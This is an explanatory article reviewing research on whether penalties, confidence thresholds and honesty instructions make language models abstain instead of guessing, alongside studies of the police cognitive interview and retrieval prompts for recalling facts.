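These figures also show that GPT-5-mini had been fairly good at choosing which questions to skip. If its best guesses were the same in both conditions, it had originally given 73% of the guesses that were right and 27% of those that were wrong (d′ of about 1.2). The experiment shows that the usual scoring would reward a developer for making a model guess more. It doesn't prove that tests caused models to guess, because it didn't change any model's training.

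### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and his colleagues propose that tests should penalise errors and state the penalty in the prompt. As with Koriat and Goldsmith's students, if a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses L points, answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right, p, is greater than L/(1 + L). This break-even probability is the threshold, t, so L = t/(1 − t).

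A threshold of 0.5 therefore requires a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2 points for 0.75.) The rule can also give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an error and t for abstaining. Answering then earns p points on average, so it is again better than abstaining only if p is greater than t.

A stated threshold is more precise than "say you don't know if you're unsure", which leaves open how unsure the model has to be. In principle, the same model could guess freely in a pub quiz and answer a doctor only when it was at least 95% sure. To do this, it would need to make a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold.

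Exams for people have used the same idea for decades. The SAT, an American college admissions test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. The break-even probability was 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which is also the chance that a random guess is right. Students therefore gained nothing on average by guessing blindly, but those who could rule out at least one option still did better on average by answering.

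People respond to such penalties, though not perfectly. In an experiment published in 2014, Katherine Baldiga gave people practice questions from SAT subject tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty, women skipped more questions than equally knowledgeable men, and people who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge. Koriat and Goldsmith's students also became more cautious under a tenfold penalty, though not by as much as the payments justified.

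### What four leading models did

The *Nature* article also reports that when the penalty for an error was 1 point, stating it in the prompt raised the scores of all four frontier models, which were among the most capable available. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question.

To raise its score from 0.05 to 0.18, GPT-5 had to drop many more wrong answers than right ones. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Skipping questions at random would have shrunk both shares in the same proportion, moving the score towards zero.

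*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that all four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at error penalties of 3 and 9 points, they didn't abstain enough to avoid a negative score and would have scored better by always abstaining.

A model can take the penalty into account and still get a negative score. At a penalty of 3, a model does better than abstaining every time only if more than 75% of the answers it gives are right, and at a penalty of 9 only if more than 90% are. An overconfident model could answer only when it put its chance of being right above 90%, as the rule requires, and still lose points because only 70% of those answers were right. To find out whether a model uses the stated threshold, researchers have to change the threshold and see whether the model's decisions change with it.

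### The threshold compared with the words "I abstain"

Moon ran this test on 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) from four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions from two public collections. Moon used the wording from the *Nature* article, which at a threshold of 0.75 begins, "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%." Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

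The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 of the questions, with results for two somewhat larger models below the average for the 12 checkpoints.

| Models and prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 checkpoints, with "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, with "I abstain" line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
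| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with "I abstain" line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention across the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold.

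Most of the rise from 4% ("no rule") to 91% ("rule and abstention line at 0.75") came from the abstention line, and very little depended on the size of the threshold. An experiment that compared only these two conditions would have looked like strong evidence that models weigh penalties.

The flat result with the extra line is partly ambiguous. If a model estimates its chance of being right at below 50% on nearly every question, it should abstain at all three thresholds. Abstention was also already at 93%, so it could not rise much further. But abstention in Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 could have risen much more, and it rose by only about three points.

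The prompts without the line give stronger evidence. A model that follows the rule might answer a question at a threshold of 0.5 and decline it at 0.9, but it should never do the reverse. Moon compared decisions across five thresholds and found such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst checkpoint. Some could be due to chance, but chance wouldn't explain why abstention fell overall as the threshold rose. Moon's experiment also can't rule out that a higher stated threshold made the models more confident in their answers.

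### What other wordings did

Moon also tested other wordings. With the threshold still at 0.75, the models abstained on 24% of questions when the rule was stated as points gained and lost, and on 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the rule. They abstained on 55% when the prompt said "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" and gave no threshold or penalty. This instruction therefore increased abstention more than any version that stated a threshold or penalty without the "I abstain" line.

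The "I abstain" line names a way to decline and forbids any reply except an answer or those words. The restriction probably didn't cause the increase in abstention. Asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know" raised it without limiting the form of the reply.

The models were more likely to abstain on questions they would have got wrong. With the line and a threshold of 0.75, they answered 9% of questions and got 84% of those right, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. Abstaining avoided about 52 errors per 100 questions but lost about 39 right answers. That is worthwhile if an error is three times as bad as a right answer is good, but not if someone is using the model to brainstorm answers and will check them all anyway.

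### When the model is told its chance of being right

The models may have failed to follow the threshold because they didn't know how likely their answers were to be correct. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was right, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers, such as 80% and 90%.

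The 12 checkpoints barely responded to the stated threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers. The models may have had trouble setting aside their own assessment of an answer, which some weighted about as heavily as the stated probability.

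Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But their abstention rose by only about three points when they had to judge their own answers, so being able to compare two given numbers wasn't enough.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can instead apply the threshold with a separate program. In Moon's version, the model first gives its best answer to a question. In a new conversation, it then judges whether that answer is true or false, and the program reads the probability the model assigns to "true". The raw probabilities are unreliable, so the program adjusts them using questions with known answers. The program releases the answer only if the adjusted probability is above the threshold.

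With this program, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The accuracy of those answers rose from 71% to 82% and then 89%. At 0.5, the program clearly scored better than the "I abstain" line, with which the models answered only 7% of questions. At 0.75, the two methods scored about the same.

The program's advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions, not from choosing them better. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, the program's choices weren't clearly more accurate than the models' own choices under the line. A model can apparently rank its answers fairly well by how likely they are to be right and still answer far too few or far too many questions.

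The program should also be adjusted on questions similar to those users will ask. Moon adjusted it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and used it on PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places. At a threshold of 0.75, it let through answers to 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than always abstaining. When Moon adjusted it on PopQA and used it on TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. A developer who adjusts such a program on easy questions could therefore let through too many wrong answers when users ask harder ones.

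### Training a model to follow a threshold

Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to follow the rule. The training examples stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and showed the model answering only when its adjusted probability of being right exceeded the threshold. Moon then tested the model on thresholds that hadn't appeared in training.

The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and its score was no better than if it had always abstained. It seems to have learned roughly how often to answer under two instructions, but not how to interpret the thresholds between them.

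Training on four thresholds worked better. Coverage fell from 64% at a threshold of 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and the model beat constant abstention at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds not used in training. But the training was fragile. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made the model answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. A user could easily add that sentence without meaning to make the model less cautious.

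Training may still work despite these failures. After similar training, a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, beat always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75, although Moon ran the training only once. Moon also describes a 2025 experiment in which other researchers trained a separate model for each penalty, and at high penalties those models did better than an external threshold. Separate models may suit a developer who always faces the same stakes, but they don't let a user change the threshold by changing the prompt, which is the main attraction of a stated rule.

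### Penalties of up to 100 points

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a method called RiskEval. The questions ranged from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The prompt stated that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The model had to give its confidence as well as its answer.

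The break-even probability is 9% for a penalty of 0.1 and 99% for a penalty of 100, so the models should have abstained much more often on the hard questions as the penalty rose. But they almost never abstained at any penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

The models' decisions often contradicted the confidence they had just stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, although at those penalties answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above about 91%. Its decisions matched its stated confidence on just 26% of questions. Wang and colleagues then added the instruction "Use your confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN," but it made almost no difference.

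The researchers also calculated what the models would have scored if a program had applied the rule to their stated confidence. GPT-5-mini's score at these penalties would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09. These scores are divided by the penalty plus one to make different penalties comparable. All ten models would have improved, but none would have scored above zero, the score for always abstaining.

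The rule didn't help more because the models were badly overconfident. A program can make a model act on its stated confidence, but the result depends on how accurate that confidence is. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of about 85% on these questions, and this typically differed from its actual accuracy by about 73 percentage points. On school mathematics, GPT-5-nano was underconfident. It got nearly everything right but stated a confidence of only 81%, so applying the rule slightly lowered its score.

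The wording of the prompt may partly explain why the models didn't abstain more often. Both versions told the model to "Provide your best answer in your own words", which sounds like a request to answer every question. Moon's extra line presented abstaining as one of two equally acceptable replies, but this prompt mentioned "ABSTAIN" in the scoring rule without presenting it that way. It also stated only the penalty, so the model had to work out the threshold. These models didn't respond to a stated penalty under this prompt, but they might have responded more under a different one.

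### Rewarding "I don't know"

A prompt can also reward a model for abstaining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that asks the model for its confidence, states the payoffs for each kind of reply, and lists five principles, including "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the standard version, a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess so they could count the right answers it had withheld.

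If a right answer earns R points, an error loses L and abstaining earns G, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the probability of being right, p, is greater than (L + G)/(R + L). The standard payoffs therefore give a threshold of 1.4/2, or 70%. Without the reward for abstaining, it would be 50%.

Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with extreme payoffs on questions from PopQA. The third column of the table shows the threshold that follows from each set of payoffs. The last two columns show how many questions the model answered among those it would have got right, and how many it declined to answer among those it would have got wrong.

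| Right / wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 90% | 48% |
| +100 / −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 94% | 40% |
| +1 / −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 91% | 47% |
| +1 / −1 | +40 | Never pays | 68% | 78% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 changed almost nothing, although it should have made the model decline nearly every question it wasn't certain about. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points had a much larger effect, but the model still gave more than two-thirds of its right answers. A right answer earned only 1 point, so the model would have maximised its score by saying "I don't know" every time.

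Moon's prompts also rewarded abstention, but raising the reward made little difference. Moon suggests that the exact amount matters much less than whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all. This fits the small models, which abstained more once the prompt stated any rule. GPT-5 mini did respond to a larger reward, but only when it was a hundred times greater.

### Separating payoffs from appeals to honesty

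Zong and colleagues removed each part of the I-CALM prompt in turn, which helps separate the effect of the payoffs from that of the principles. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, with two simpler prompts for comparison.

| Prompt | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 47% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 78% |
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 64% |
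| Without payoffs | 76% | 57% |
| Without principles | 68% | 58% |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 74% |

Both the payoffs and the principles made the model answer fewer questions, and the answers it gave were more accurate. The payoffs lowered coverage by 20 percentage points and the principles by 12. Asking the model to state its confidence had the opposite effect. Without that request, the payoffs and principles together made the model decline three-quarters of the questions.

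The principles are especially relevant because they resemble an instruction not to make things up. Zong and colleagues conclude that the principles make a model better at choosing which answers to withhold. Their measure, the share of right answers given minus the share of wrong answers given, rose from 0.38 to 0.44 when they added the principles. But this measure can rise just because a model that was answering too freely becomes more cautious.

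That seems to be what happened with GPT-5 mini. With the principles, it gave 81% of its right answers, down from 90%, and 36% of its wrong ones, down from 52%. Discrimination (d′) stayed at about 1.2, so the principles raised the report criterion without helping the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Results for other models are more encouraging. When the researchers built up the prompt in steps, adding the principles produced the largest improvement in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the older Llama 3 8B. Gemini also did better with the full prompt than with simple permission to say "I don't know", giving 88% of its right answers instead of 84%, and 50% of its wrong ones instead of 53%. Greater caution can't explain an increase in right answers, so some part of the prompt must have improved the model's choices about when to answer or the answers themselves, but the comparison doesn't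 show which part.

Simple permission was useless for Llama, which then declined 99.8% of the questions. With the full prompt, it answered 45%. Small models in Moon's experiment responded similarly to the "I abstain" line, so a short instruction that works well in a large model may make a small one stop answering almost entirely.

### Do the results for large and small models conflict?

Unlike Moon's small models, the frontier models in the *Nature* article abstained more as the threshold rose. Different questions or wording probably don't explain this difference. Moon also gave four of the small models the article's rule with questions from SimpleQA Verified, the collection used for the comparison with the frontier models. None of the four abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75.

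That leaves the models themselves as the most likely explanation. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model made more use of the threshold when told the probability that its answer was right. Larger models may be better at applying a numerical rule, or their developers may have trained them on more tasks that require it. At a threshold of 0.75, one larger model, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, also scored much higher than it would have by always abstaining. But this was because its choices happened to suit that penalty, as raising the threshold hardly changed how often it abstained.

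The RiskEval results are harder to reconcile with the *Nature* article, because Wang and colleagues tested some capable models and found almost no response to penalties. Their prompt didn't state the threshold and asked for a best answer, and either choice could have hidden a response. Several of their models were also smaller versions of frontier systems, such as GPT-5-mini, while the article includes results for GPT-5 itself.

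In other experiments, large models adjusted to such instructions, but imperfectly. Moon describes a 2025 study by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues in which frontier models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for a wrong answer grew, but didn't maximise their scores. They made better decisions when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as the confidence threshold in their instructions rose, although GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

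Large models can therefore adjust in the right direction when a prompt states a threshold, but the stated number does not reliably predict their confidence when they answer. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" would have to test the model on similar questions to find out how accurate its answers are under that instruction.

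## Does the cognitive interview bring out more truth or more invention?

With the cognitive interview, a method psychologists designed for police to question witnesses, people report many more correct details and a few more false ones, so the share of details that are correct hardly changes. The interview is supposed to help them remember more, whereas permission to say "don't know" works by letting people leave answers out.

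### Four ways of searching memory

The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the interview in the 1980s, partly as an alternative to hypnosis. American police sometimes hypnotised witnesses to help them remember, but critics argued that this also led witnesses to invent details, and several states restricted such evidence in court. Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues (1986), in *Memory Enhancement Techniques for Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime*, set out four instructions that a witness hears before the questioning starts:

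1. Think back to the scene, including the rooms, the weather, any smells, the people nearby and how you felt.
2. Report everything, even things that seem unimportant.
3. Go through the events in different orders, such as backwards, or starting from whatever impressed you most.
4. Recall the events from other perspectives, for example by taking the role of someone else who was there.

The instructions rest on two ideas about memory. One is that a cue works better the more it has in common with the memory. Someone who saw a robbery may remember more if they go back to the street, and if that isn't practical, picturing the street may have some of the same effect. The other is that a memory has many parts and can be reached by several routes, so a different cue may bring back a detail that the first one missed. A trivial detail may lead to an important one, and telling the story backwards may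 bring back things that people skip when they tell it in order.

Each instruction could also let in errors. "Report everything" seems the most likely to lower the report criterion, but the interviewer explains it by saying that witnesses sometimes hold back details that may not seem important. This asks witnesses to include details that seem trivial, not ones they doubt, though some may take it as an invitation to guess. Changing perspective seems riskier, because the interviewer asks what another person "must have seen", which the witness often has to infer. Picturing the scene also made false childhood memories more common, although a witness at least has a real event to picture.

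### The first trials with police interviewers

Geiselman and colleagues showed 89 students one of four police training films. Each film lasted about four minutes and depicted a violent crime or a dangerous police call. Two days later, 17 experienced interviewers, including police detectives and CIA investigators, questioned the students individually. Some used the cognitive interview, some used hypnosis, and the rest questioned the students as they normally would. Every student first described the film freely.

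The researchers counted two kinds of false detail separately. An "incorrect" detail got something in the film wrong, such as a person's hair colour. A "confabulated" detail described something the film hadn't shown, such as a face that never appeared on screen. Both are confabulation in the broader sense if the witness states them as fact.

| Average per student | Cognitive interview | Standard interview |
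|---|---|---|
| Correct details | 41.2 | 29.4 |
| Incorrect details | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Confabulated details | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Share of details correct | 84% | 82% |

The cognitive interview produced about 12 more correct details and 1.5 more false ones than the standard interview, so nearly nine out of ten of the extra details were right. The extra details didn't come from asking more questions, because cognitive interviewers asked an average of 55, compared with 69 in the standard interview. Hypnosis produced about 38 correct details in total, nearly as many as the cognitive interview.

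The differences in false details were not statistically significant. Geiselman and colleagues argued that if students had simply become more willing to talk, errors should have risen too, and concluded that the interview improves memory without lowering the criterion. But errors did rise slightly, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real increase. Later research put the average increase in errors at about 0.28 standard deviations. An experiment with 33 students in one group and 26 in the other would fail to detect an increase of that size about four times out of five.

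A second trial, with 51 people who were not students, showed a smaller benefit. The cognitive interview added about six correct details, or 17%, and again errors did not rise significantly.

### What the enhanced version added

In the late 1980s, Fisher and Geiselman examined how police questioned witnesses. *Narrative Recall in an Investigative Interview* (Fontaine, 2016) describes the two most common faults they found. Police interrupted often, which breaks a witness's concentration and teaches the witness to keep answers short. They also relied on narrow questions such as "What colour was the hat?", which bring out only what the interviewer thought to ask about.

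The enhanced cognitive interview was a response to these faults. The interviewer builds rapport, asks open questions and lets the witness control the conversation. The interviewer may also say that they weren't there and don't know what happened, which Fontaine calls a naivety statement. The developers drew on memory research and on fields such as journalism, medicine and oral history. *Interviewing cooperative witnesses* groups the interview's principles under cognition, social dynamics and communication.

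Interviewers may add a warning against invention. In one version, they told witnesses to give as much detail as possible but said that they "should not guess or make things up", and that they could say they didn't know. People now use almost the same words with language models. The warning conflicts with "report everything" if witnesses hear that as a request for doubtful details. But a witness who takes both instructions literally can follow both by reporting every detail that seems true, however trivial.

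### How errors can rise while accuracy holds steady

Köhnken, Milne and colleagues (1999), in *The cognitive interview*, combined 55 comparisons from 42 studies, with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Compared with a control interview, the cognitive interview increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and incorrect ones by 0.28. Accuracy was 85% with the cognitive interview and 82% with standard interviews.

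Witnesses can make more errors and still be slightly more accurate, because they also say more. Suppose that a standard interview produces 50 details, 82% of them right. The table shows what happens if a different interview adds 30 more, depending on how reliable the added details are.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard interview | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 30 details added, 90% right | 68 | 12 | 85% |
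| 30 details added, 50% right | 56 | 24 | 70% |

In the middle row, the number of errors rises by a third but accuracy improves, because the added details are more reliable than the original ones. Overall accuracy falls only if the added details are less reliable than the rest, so their reliability is the most important thing to know. In Fontaine's example, one witness reports ten details, all correct, and another reports 20, of which five are wrong. Half of the second witness's ten extra details are therefore wrong. The share of extra details that were wrong in Geiselman's first trial was far lower.

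A detective may still care more about the number of errors than the percentage. Twelve false leads take longer to check than nine, and a single wrong detail about a getaway car could seriously mislead an investigation.

Köhnken and colleagues also found that the enhanced version produced more errors than the original. The added rapport and open questions therefore didn't make witnesses more careful, though witnesses may also have said more. The rise in errors was larger for adults than for children. Correct details increased more when witnesses had seen a live staged event rather than a video, and when they had taken part in it, which is encouraging for interviews about real crimes.

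Later research has produced broadly similar results. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) reviewed 25 years of studies in a paper also called *The cognitive interview*. According to Fontaine's summary, they found a larger increase in correct details (1.20 standard deviations), a similar increase in errors (0.24) and no loss of accuracy.

### Testing the instructions separately

Geiselman and colleagues tested two of the four original instructions separately. They showed 60 students a video of a bank robbery and, five minutes later, asked them to write down what they remembered. Students asked only to write down the facts gave 17.7 correct details and 2.2 incorrect ones. Those told to think back to the scene gave 23.3 correct and 1.5 incorrect. Those told to leave nothing out also gave significantly more correct details than the first group, and only 1.0 incorrect. Students who received all four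 instructions gave the most correct details, 27.7.

Errors went down, although not significantly, when students were told to "report everything". They should have gone up if the instruction had lowered the criterion. With about 15 students in each group and very few errors to count, the experiment can't rule out a small increase, but it gives no sign of a large one. A witness questioned weeks after a crime will have more doubtful memories to report than a student who saw a video five minutes earlier.

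The researchers did not test the other two instructions this way, because they had noticed them working in recordings of earlier interviews. That is weak evidence, since the recordings can't show what a witness would have remembered without the instructions. Fontaine cites several later studies in which changing the order or the perspective added little or nothing and made the interview longer. In a survey, 96 British police officers rated these two instructions the least useful and used them least.

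Fontaine tested other parts of the interview in three experiments. Both the instruction to think back to the scene and the naivety statement made witnesses report more, but only the naivety statement made their details more precise. Fontaine also concluded that thinking back to the scene made witnesses less sensitive to their own errors. Perhaps a vivid picture of the scene makes wrong details feel as real as right ones. But in the bank robbery experiment, the same kind of instruction was associated with fewer errors, and overall accuracy didn't fall in Fontaine's experiments either.

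Fontaine's third experiment included an instruction not to guess. She expected it to make reports shorter and more accurate, as a higher criterion would. Instead, witnesses gave more correct information. She suggests that the instruction helped them judge their memories better, though it could also have made them search longer before answering. This is one of the few results in which a plain request not to guess seems to do more than make people cautious, and the experiment would be worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

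An instruction to report details also helped in that experiment, making reports fuller and more precise without making witnesses less accurate or leading them to express more uncertainty. If they had been adding guesses, they would probably have used more phrases like "I think".

### Resistance to misleading questions

A witness who is trying hard to remember might accept whatever the interviewer implies. Geiselman and colleagues tested this by staging an argument in front of 42 students, in which two men interrupted a lecture-room experiment and took away the projector. Two days later, each student answered a question that contained a false detail, such as a green backpack when the real one was blue, and then had to recall that detail of the event.

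Among students given the cognitive interview, 49% gave the planted false answer and 15% gave the correct one, compared with 60% and 5% in the standard condition. Each difference amounts to only two or three students. A more telling difference is that 30% of the cognitive interview group remarked, without being asked, that the experimenter had tried to mislead them, compared with 5% of the standard group.

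When the question included a *correct* detail, students who had the cognitive interview were less likely to repeat it (55%, compared with 65%) and more likely to say they didn't know (31%, compared with 20%). Geiselman and colleagues did not consider this a loss, because those students had not found the detail in their own memories. Warnings about misinformation can also lead people to report fewer true details.

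### A written version for crowds

When a crime has dozens of witnesses, police can't interview them all promptly. The self-administered interview, which Fiona Gabbert and colleagues introduced in 2009, is a written version of the cognitive interview that witnesses complete on their own. It keeps the instructions to think back to the scene and report everything, and adds prompts about the people involved and a request for a sketch.

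*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) combined 17 comparisons between accounts written using this interview and other accounts written just after the event. The interview increased correct details by 0.99 standard deviations, but it also increased errors by 0.75, far more than in the face-to-face research, and accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower. Two of the review's five authors helped develop the interview and own its copyright, though they offer it for free. Studies by its developers did not report significantly larger benefits than other studies.

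In a 2014 study by Lorraine Hope and colleagues, witnesses who used the written interview gave 126 correct details and 9.6 incorrect ones, compared with 68 and 4.4 for a control group. Errors more than doubled, but accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%.

The method doesn't always produce more truth. In another 2014 study, by Katie Maras and colleagues, autistic adults who used the written interview gave about as many correct details as those who didn't (33 and 34), but made about twice as many errors (8.6 and 4.2). Other adults who used it gave 12 more correct details than their control group and were just as accurate. Each group had only about 16 people, so the result for autistic witnesses needs confirming, but it is the clearest case here of an interview increasing errors without increasing correct details.

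### Better memory or more willingness to report?

Horry and colleagues say that a rise in both correct and incorrect details suggests a lower report criterion, meaning that people report details they are less sure of. Better retrieval could also explain the rise, because some of the extra memories people retrieve will be wrong.

The accuracy of the extra details is more informative. Compared with free recall, the written interview added an average of 23 correct details and 3.3 incorrect ones per witness. About 87% of the added details were therefore correct, compared with about 91% of the details in the free-recall accounts. If the interview only made witnesses willing to report details they were less sure of, those in the free-recall group would have had to hold back more than 20 details each that were very likely to be true.

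People may have left out details they remembered for reasons other than doubt. They may not mention the colour of a door, for example, because it seems irrelevant or because nobody asked. The instruction to "report everything" and the naivety statement could then increase correct details without improving memory or encouraging guesses. The written interview's advantage in correct details was 1.14 standard deviations over free recall, but only 0.21 over accounts that also had some structure. The second figure comes from only three comparisons and is very imprecise, but it suggests that ordinary prompting may supply much of the benefit.

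These explanations are hard to separate because an interview has no fixed list of questions. As Fontaine notes, researchers can't see what a witness remembered and chose not to say, so they can't count false abstentions or measure discrimination as Koriat and Goldsmith did. Some have asked witnesses afterwards how confident they were. When Carl Martin Allwood and colleagues did this in 2005, confidence separated right from wrong details less well after a cognitive interview than after a comparison interview. They thought the cognitive interview had drawn out details witnesses would otherwise have withheld. But they collected the ratings two weeks later, and Fontaine objects that witnesses may by then have lost confidence in precise details they had been sure of at the time.

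The written interview's effect on later accounts is harder to attribute to a lower criterion for reporting details, because both groups took the same later test. Witnesses who had completed the interview gave more correct details (by 0.56 standard deviations) and were about 3 percentage points more accurate. Recalling an event soon after it happens seems to preserve the memory. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the interview itself, because in about half of the comparisons the control group had not recalled the event before that test. The benefit appeared smaller when the controls had written a free account, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

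More searching can produce only so much good information. In *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013) gave 80 people two cognitive interviews about a two-minute film of a woman being followed home. The interviewers told them not to guess or make things up, but in the first interview they still gave an average of 12 wrong details along with 63 right ones. Every group received the instruction, so the study can't show whether it prevented other errors.

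The second interview added nearly 15 new correct details and six new errors. About 71% of the new details were right, compared with 84% of the details in the first interview. When the first interview was a week after the film, the accuracy of new details dropped to about 65%. Odinot and colleagues see the second interview as worthwhile because it lowered overall accuracy only slightly, to 81% across both interviews. But that average overstates the accuracy of the new details. A detective has reason to check details that first come up in a second interview more carefully than those from the first, even if the witness has promised not to guess.

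## Can prompts that guide retrieval do for models what the interview does for witnesses?

Prompts that guide retrieval can help a language model recall facts that it has learned but can't produce when asked directly. If the model never learned the fact, more searching may only produce a more detailed invention. Current models do much of this searching without being told to, so adding an instruction to do so usually helps little.

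Most of the cognitive interview's instructions roughly correspond to prompts for language models. Asking a witness to picture the scene again resembles asking a model to recite related facts before answering. Asking the witness to go through events in a different order resembles having the model check a draft with new questions, and "report everything" resembles a request for a long answer. Researchers have tested these prompts separately, not combined into a single interview. *MemoCue* (2025) reverses the roles by using a model to give people cues that help them remember.

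### Facts that a model has learned but can't recall

An interview can improve recall only if the witness remembers more than they first report. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined whether models have also learned facts that they fail to recall when asked. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had learned a fact, they showed it the article up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they could ask in one direction where Oasis played their first gig, and in the other which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

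GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had learned 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11% or 12%. For a model, seeing the article again is the closest equivalent to a witness's return to the street where the robbery happened.

The scoring exaggerates the gap. A model counted as having learned a fact if it passed either of the two tests with the article, but as able to recall it only if it passed all four tests without the article. A model that merely answered inconsistently would show some gap too.

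Comparing common and rare facts is more informative. The table shows Gemini-3-Pro's results on facts from the most-visited and least-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini-3-Pro | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts learned | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Learned facts recalled without reasoning | 85% | 63% |
| Learned facts recalled with reasoning | 96% | 83% |

The model had learned nearly as many rare facts as common ones but recalled far fewer of them, and reasoning helped most with the rare ones. That is encouraging for prompts that guide retrieval. But even the rare facts came from Wikipedia, and a model may have learned nothing about an ordinary person's birthday. Small models also know less. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 hadn't learned 85% of the facts.

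### Reciting related facts first

People who ask a model a question rarely have the article that contains the answer, so the model has to supply the context itself. In one example from *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one.

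To test whether such facts help, the researchers collected them from the model's reasoning on 2,000 questions and removed any that gave away the answer. They then gave the model each question with its remaining facts and switched reasoning off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. In the Nepal example, a list of the first nine kings was enough for it to name the tenth.

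Extra text before the answer also helps when it has no content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with answering directly, this raised accuracy from 21% to 26% on one set of questions and from 46% to 55% on another. A prompt that asks a model to state relevant facts before answering could therefore work partly because the model writes more text. An experiment needs a condition with filler text to separate the effect of the added length from the effect of the facts.

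Telling a model to reason adds little if it already does so. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four reasoning models. Correct answers rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. When the researchers stopped three of the models from reasoning, correct answers fell by 6.9 points, so the models were already getting most of the benefit of reasoning without the instruction. Training one model with rewards for right answers helped more than the instruction did, raising its score on new trivia questions from 60% to 70%.

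The instruction to work step by step may have mattered more for older models. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) reports that, in tests of models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, step-by-step prompts reduced hallucinations when the wording of the prompt had contributed to them.

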